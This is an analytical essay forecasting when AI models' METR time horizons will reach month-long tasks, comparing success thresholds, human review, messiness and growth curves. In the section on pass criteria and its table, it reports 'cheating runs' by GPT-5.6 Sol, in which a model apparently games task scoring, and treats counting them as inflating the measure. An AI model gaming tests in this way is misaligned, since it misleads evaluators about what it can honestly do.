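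Feedback from maintainers would raise $q$. Suppose maintainers accept half of the changes that pass the tests, and their comments let the AI fix 60 percent of the rest. The accepted share then rises to 80 percent. There was no 50% horizon before the feedback, but now there is one, and at METR's average slope it is 56 percent as long as the horizon based on tests alone. If a second round of feedback fixes 60 percent of the changes still rejected, the accepted share reaches 92 percent and an 80% horizon exists again.

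A horizon measured this way describes an AI with a human reviewer, so the reviewer's time should be counted too. Maintainers spent only 3.5 minutes on average grading a solution to one of METR's own issues, although writing useful comments would take longer. METR also warns that halving the number of times a person has to step in may not halve that person's work, because the remaining failures will probably be more complicated.

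There is already some evidence that models can overcome this difficulty without feedback. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement in METR's study was in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. The share of work that reviewers accept therefore varies between developers, so a trend could jump just because it switches from one developer's models to another's.

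### Messier tasks

The best evidence on whether AI time horizons grow more slowly on messier tasks comes from Kwa and colleagues, who rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. A task gets a point for each kind that applies, such as lacking purely automatic scoring, involving a changing environment, or giving the AI no way to check its answer.

AIs did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. The average task scored 3.2 for messiness and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Messiness could therefore lower success rates on real projects by a large amount, but the tasks cover too narrow a range of scores to estimate how much.

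But success rates improved about equally on the messier and tidier halves of the task set. On tasks shorter than an hour, they rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. If messiness had removed a fixed share of successes, the messier half would have gained fewer points. On these tasks, at least, messiness lowered the success rate but did not slow its improvement.

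This partly supports treating stricter standards as a level shift. Most of METR's messy tasks have automatic scoring, so the comparison mainly tests whether AI copes with difficult conditions, not whether people would accept its work. The raters also chose kinds of messiness that they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the penalty may look larger than it would for much older or newer models.

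Changes that make a task messier for people can even help an AI. Kwa and colleagues modified a task in which the goal is to find a fact in a collection of documents. They replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and made the question vaguer. People's average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34 to 50 percent. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing and guessed. Without that phrase, it searched more widely and found the right file more often.

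## How the choices move the forecast date for month-long tasks

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues predicted that the 50% horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" extends its trend line to 167 hours, or one month of work, and takes the range of dates from random resamples of the data. The range therefore covers errors in measuring existing models but not the possibility that the trend itself changes, which the paper considers a bigger source of uncertainty.

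The trend has sped up. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute horizon of February 2025 had kept doubling every seven months, the best horizon would have been about eight hours by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's update that month put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one work week. If that means 40 hours at METR's usual 50% success rate, the model is about 16 months ahead of the seven-month trend. The doubling time would now have to lengthen to almost a year for models to reach month-long tasks at 50% success as late as the early end of the original forecast range.

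No model has yet passed 167 hours under METR's standard scoring, so the dates for both 50 and 80 percent are still open.

### From a horizon to a date

The wait is the number of doublings still needed, multiplied by the doubling time $T$:

$$\text{wait} = T\,\log_2\frac{167\text{ hours}}{\text{current horizon}}$$

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026 with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. A month-long task is 14 times the 50% horizon and 143 times the 80% horizon, or 3.8 and 7.2 doublings away. At METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the 50% horizon would reach a month in March 2027 and the 80% horizon in March 2028. At the older doubling time of seven months, the dates are April 2028 and April 2030.

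Raising the required success rate delays the forecast date by one year if growth stays fast and two years if it slows. Uncertainty in the starting figure moves the date by about as much. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the low end of Opus 4.6's interval (5.3 hours) puts the 50% date in August 2027, and the high end (66 hours) puts it at the end of June 2026, which has already passed.

GPT-6 Astra is a more recent starting point. Its 50% horizon of 40 hours is 2.1 doublings short of a month-long task. Its 80% horizon would be about eight hours, or 4.4 doublings short, if it has the fivefold gap between the two horizons that the better curve fits give for recent models. Counting from METR's publication on 20 November 2026, a 3.6-month doubling time gives July 2027 at 50% and March 2028 at 80%. These dates are slightly late because the model came out before METR published its result.

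The 80% date is the same as the one calculated from Opus 4.6, but the 50% date is later. At 3.6 months per doubling, Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would have grown to about 75 hours by November, nearly twice the work week that METR found. Growth may have slowed a little, but TH2 also has different tasks from TH1.1, and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high. Correcting for errors in the human times lowered it to between seven and eight hours, which would have grown to between 40 and 50 hours at the same rate.

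### Dates under other pass criteria

The table also includes different rules for cheating runs and different standards of human review. It assumes the same doubling time under every criterion. A dash means there is no sound basis for an 80% estimate.

| Starting point and pass criterion | 50%, fast growth (3.6 months) | 50%, slow growth (7 months) | 80%, fast growth | 80%, slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
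| Opus 4.6, METR's scoring | March 2027 | April 2028 | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| GPT-6 Astra, METR's scoring | July 2027 | February 2028 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs fail | August 2027 | September 2028 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs removed | October 2026 | March 2027 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs pass | by June 2026 | by June 2026 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, reviewers accept 90% of passing work | August 2027 | April 2028 | July 2028 | February 2030 |
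| GPT-6 Astra, review cuts the horizon sevenfold | May 2028 | September 2029 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, reviewers accept half of passing work or less | no date | no date | no date | no date |
| AI agents on OpenAI's own research tasks | September 2028 | June 2030 | September 2029 | April 2032 |

Whether a model has reached the month-long mark depends on how cheating runs are counted. If they count as successes, GPT-5.6 Sol passed the mark in June 2026, although METR's later result for GPT-6 Astra makes that estimate look even less believable as a measure of honest work. Removing the cheating runs gives a forecast date of October 2026, which has passed without METR reporting a month-long horizon.

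How much human review delays the forecast dates depends on how much of the passing work reviewers would accept. If they accepted 90 percent at every task length, review would delay the 50% date by one or two months and the 80% date by four to eight. METR found a sevenfold cut in Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon when real maintainers judged its code, and a cut of that size delays the 50% date by 10 to 20 months. If reviewers reject at least half of all passing work, neither date can be forecast until the acceptance rate improves.

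### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its coding agents perform on the company's own research tasks, which are work that people needed done. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents finish 46 percent of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They pass 79 percent of jobs checking on training runs but fail about three quarters of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

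A 46% pass rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two and a half hours, compared with a work week on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that at 80% success, estimates based on METR's data are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts those internal horizons at an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google.

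Horizons on real work are much shorter, but Naam's comparison is still consistent with METR's newest result. Thirty-three times 16 minutes is about nine hours, close to the eight hours estimated here for GPT-6 Astra, even though the comparison converts scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into horizons instead of measuring them directly.

Naam discusses the objection that some delegated tasks may have been impossible. If 10% were impossible and the rest followed a logistic curve with METR's average slope, the measured 80% horizon would be less than half what it would be without the impossible tasks. A reduction of that size could account for only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

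The dates for OpenAI's tasks also assume that horizons grow as fast on them as on METR's tasks. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Four months is too short to establish a reliable growth rate, but the slower growth is a reason to treat September 2029 as optimistic.

### How much the growth rate matters

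Whether fast growth will last is disputed. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, estimates that horizons are now growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and developers can no longer expand it as quickly. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same pace METR reported in November, so the slowdown had not appeared in METR's trend by then.

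A slowdown would delay the 80% date more than the 50% date, because the 80% horizon needs more doublings to reach a month. Slow growth from GPT-6 Astra onward would delay the 50% date by seven months and the 80% date by 15. If growth stayed fast until the 50% horizon reached a month in July 2027, then slowed to one doubling every seven months, the 80% horizon would reach a month in November 2028 instead of March 2028.

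Errors in the human times move the forecast date less. Even the 2.3-fold shift that ErnestScribbler found for a large systematic error is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by only about four months at the recent pace. TH2 is more exposed to such errors than the earlier task sets because most of its human times are estimates.

All of these dates also depend on each doubling beyond 40 hours taking as long as the ones before it, which Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume.

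### Steady or accelerating growth

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss calculated how much the dates depend on the shape of the growth curve, using runs from TH1.1, with GPT-5.2 among the newest models. Steady exponential growth fits the runs about as well as two curves in which growth accelerates. The quadratic curve always accelerates, while the power-law curve can also slow down but accelerated when fitted to these runs. The table gives the average predicted date for a one-month horizon, with 95% intervals in brackets.

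| Growth | 50% | 80%, typical task | 80%, random task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | February 2029 (July 2028–October 2029) | October 2030 (December 2029–October 2031) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | February 2028 (May 2027–February 2029) | January 2029 (December 2027–August 2030) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | April 2028 (August 2027–June 2029) | June 2029 (May 2028–February 2031) |

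Raising the required success rate from 50 to 80 percent delays the forecast date for month-long tasks by three to five months if the 80 percent applies to a task of typical difficulty, and by 14 to 25 months if it applies to a task picked at random. Assuming quadratic instead of steady growth brings the date forward by 10 to 21 months. The growth assumption therefore moves the date more than the success rate does under the first definition, and somewhat less under the second.

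Moss estimates that the definition changes the date by at most about a year. This holds for quadratic growth, where the dates are 11 months apart, but with steady growth they are 20 months apart. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, 20 months is a 25-fold difference in the horizon, and the simpler analyses of METR's runs do not support a gap that large. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, Moss's steady trend would reach a one-month horizon at 80% in about July 2029, ten months after it does at 50%.

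The dates look late. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubling every 4.3 months, the time horizon would reach 167 hours, or one working month, in June 2027. That is 15 months before Moss's date for steady growth. Moss may have counted a month as about 730 calendar hours, or the fitted line may run below the record-setting models. Neither would change the differences between the dates much, and those differences are more useful than the dates.

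The shape of growth matters much more for longer tasks. Moss also predicts that the 50% horizon will reach 125 years in July 2032 with steady growth and in December 2029 with quadratic growth. These dates are 31 months apart, up from 10 months for the shorter tasks. The extra wait for 80% success on a random task is still 25 months with steady growth, as the delay formula implies, but it shrinks to 12 months with quadratic growth.

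Past data help only to a limited extent in choosing a curve. METR reports that an exponential fitted its models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. When Moss tried a curve of that kind, the data hardly changed Moss's initial assumption about that date. Moss also fitted a curve that levels off, which matched the runs about as well as the others but almost never reached a one-month horizon. METR found in its November update that exponential progress had continued, which makes an early plateau less likely.

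In longer-range forecasts, the choice of curve can outweigh every other choice. In METR's January notes, Thomas Kwa cites the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One of the model's parameters sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, and changing it can move the forecast date for automated coding to anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

### AI 2027 and its 80 percent line

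*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating coding and then AI research. Its forecast used the 80% horizon and assumed that growth would accelerate.

After METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread compared the model's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with the accelerating line in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours at the end of 2025. The commenter called the result strong evidence against accelerating growth, since no model was likely to do eight times as well as GPT-5 within a few months.

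No model reached the scenario's four-hour line, which requires an 80% success rate. GPT-5.2, released in December, had an 80% horizon of roughly 55 minutes, about two doublings short. But Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes by then, and someone who overlooked the 80% requirement could have concluded from that figure that progress was slightly ahead of the scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, later graded it on a wider set of measures in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They put progress on the quantitative predictions at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and raised that to about 75 percent in July 2026. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of taking place during 2027.

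### How other forecasters chose

In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt also used an 80 percent requirement, choosing one-month tasks as the point at which automation might start to speed up AI research substantially. GPT-5 was 8.6 doublings short of that point. At one doubling every 170 days, models would reach it in about four years, in mid-2029. ryan_greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance that they would reach it by the start of 2028, which would require a doubling every 96 days.

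In METR's latest trend, time horizons double every 110 days. Starting from the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, that trend reaches month-long tasks at an 80% success rate in March 2028. If recent growth continues, an outcome that looked unlikely in 2025 would miss its target date by only a couple of months.

The later AI Futures model kept the 80% requirement but changed the required task length. It forecasts the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. With no engineers left to repair its failures, an AI that succeeds half the time would hardly be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo at first required an 80% horizon of three years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) explains that he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 was so impressive.

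Lowering the required horizon from three years to one saves only about six months, because the difference is 1.6 doublings and Kokotajlo's new doubling time is four months. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 saves about 16 months on the way from Opus 4.6 to a one-year horizon. Kokotajlo and colleagues made both changes at once, and Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

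Even then, steady growth from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would reach one year (2,000 working hours) only in September 2029. The mid-2028 median therefore depends on growth speeding up. If the required success rate were 50%, steady growth would reach one year in July 2028.

By August the group had grown less comfortable basing its forecast on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers. They prefer the second, which extrapolates a measured speedup and so doesn't require a success rate or a task length.

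In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again relied on a measured speedup in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although progress had lagged the scenario on most quantitative measures. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Naam found that the scenario's 80% horizons were more than 100 times those on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

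On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best model's 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure in case the recent speedup was real. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, so reaching the median would take only one more doubling in almost eleven months. In early March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December.

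METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is at the optimistic end of the January forecast range but less than half of the March guess. The March revision relied on a shaky estimate for Opus 4.6 and seems to have overcorrected, although TH2 may not be equivalent to the tasks Cotra had in mind, and newer models may have done better since.

### Which success rate matters for automation

The main argument for using the 50% horizon is that METR can estimate it with the fewest assumptions, but that advantage disappeared on TH1.1 as the best models approached its longest tasks. On TH2, a 40-hour horizon depends on tasks whose human times are mostly estimates. The 50% horizon is still a sensible way to compare models and measure growth, but for the strongest models it is no longer clearly the more precise figure.

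People who want to predict unsupervised work have good reason to require a higher success rate. A month of work at 40 hours a week is about 21 working days. Suppose an AI has an 80 percent chance of completing each day's work, and any uncorrected failure ruins the project. Without supervision, it would complete the whole month's work less than 1 percent of the time. If a person checked the work daily, they would have to redo only about four days of it, so the AI would still save most of the work.

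Kwa thinks some tasks need a success rate of at least 98%, far above 80%. On a logistic curve with METR's average slope, the 98% horizon is 6.5 doublings below the 50% horizon. In a projection that starts from GPT-6 Astra, the 98% horizon would reach one month in June 2029 with fast growth and in November 2031 with slow growth. Those dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve, so they give only a rough idea of the delay from requiring 98% success.

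How reliable an AI needs to be on a task depends on how long checking its work takes and what happens when a failure goes unnoticed. Suppose a person can check the AI's work on a month-long task in a tenth of a month, always notices failures, and then spends a month redoing the task. Using the AI saves time on average if it succeeds more than 10 percent of the time. The person spends an average of 0.6 months per task at 50 percent success and 0.3 months at 80 percent.

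Suppose the person misses one failure in five, and each missed failure does damage equal to 20 months of work. The AI then has to succeed about 81 percent of the time to be worth using. If the damage equals 200 months of work, it has to succeed about 98 percent of the time. The damage from a missed failure differs so much between, say, a draft report and a change to a bank's payment system that a single required success rate can't be right for all month-long tasks.

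Retrying lowers the required success rate only a little, because repeated runs at the same task tend to have the same result. Dividing up the work may matter more. Cotra argues that an hour of debugging is hard to split among several people, while a month-long software project usually benefits from being split. If that were true of all long projects, AI agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some planning and others carrying out the pieces. Month-long projects would then not require a month-long horizon.

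Cotra doubts that this will fully work. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But AI agents are cheap enough to run, and patient enough, to keep far more detailed records than human teams do, which could make up for some of the lost context. Tom Cunningham of METR has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need, since a team already splits the work as far as possible.

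METR's definition partly allows for this. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they can easily be divided. But many real projects can be only partly divided. They also involve colleagues, whereas no task in METR's earlier sets had the AI exchange messages with a person. Kwa therefore sees no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or would need the usual guidance from a manager.

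Going from completing month-long test tasks to replacing engineers could also take longer than going from 50 to 80 percent success. In 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated a median of about two years between an 80% horizon of one month and full automation of research engineering, even allowing for AI's help along the way. Starting from GPT-6 Astra, going from 50 to 80 percent takes about eight months with fast growth and 16 with slow growth.
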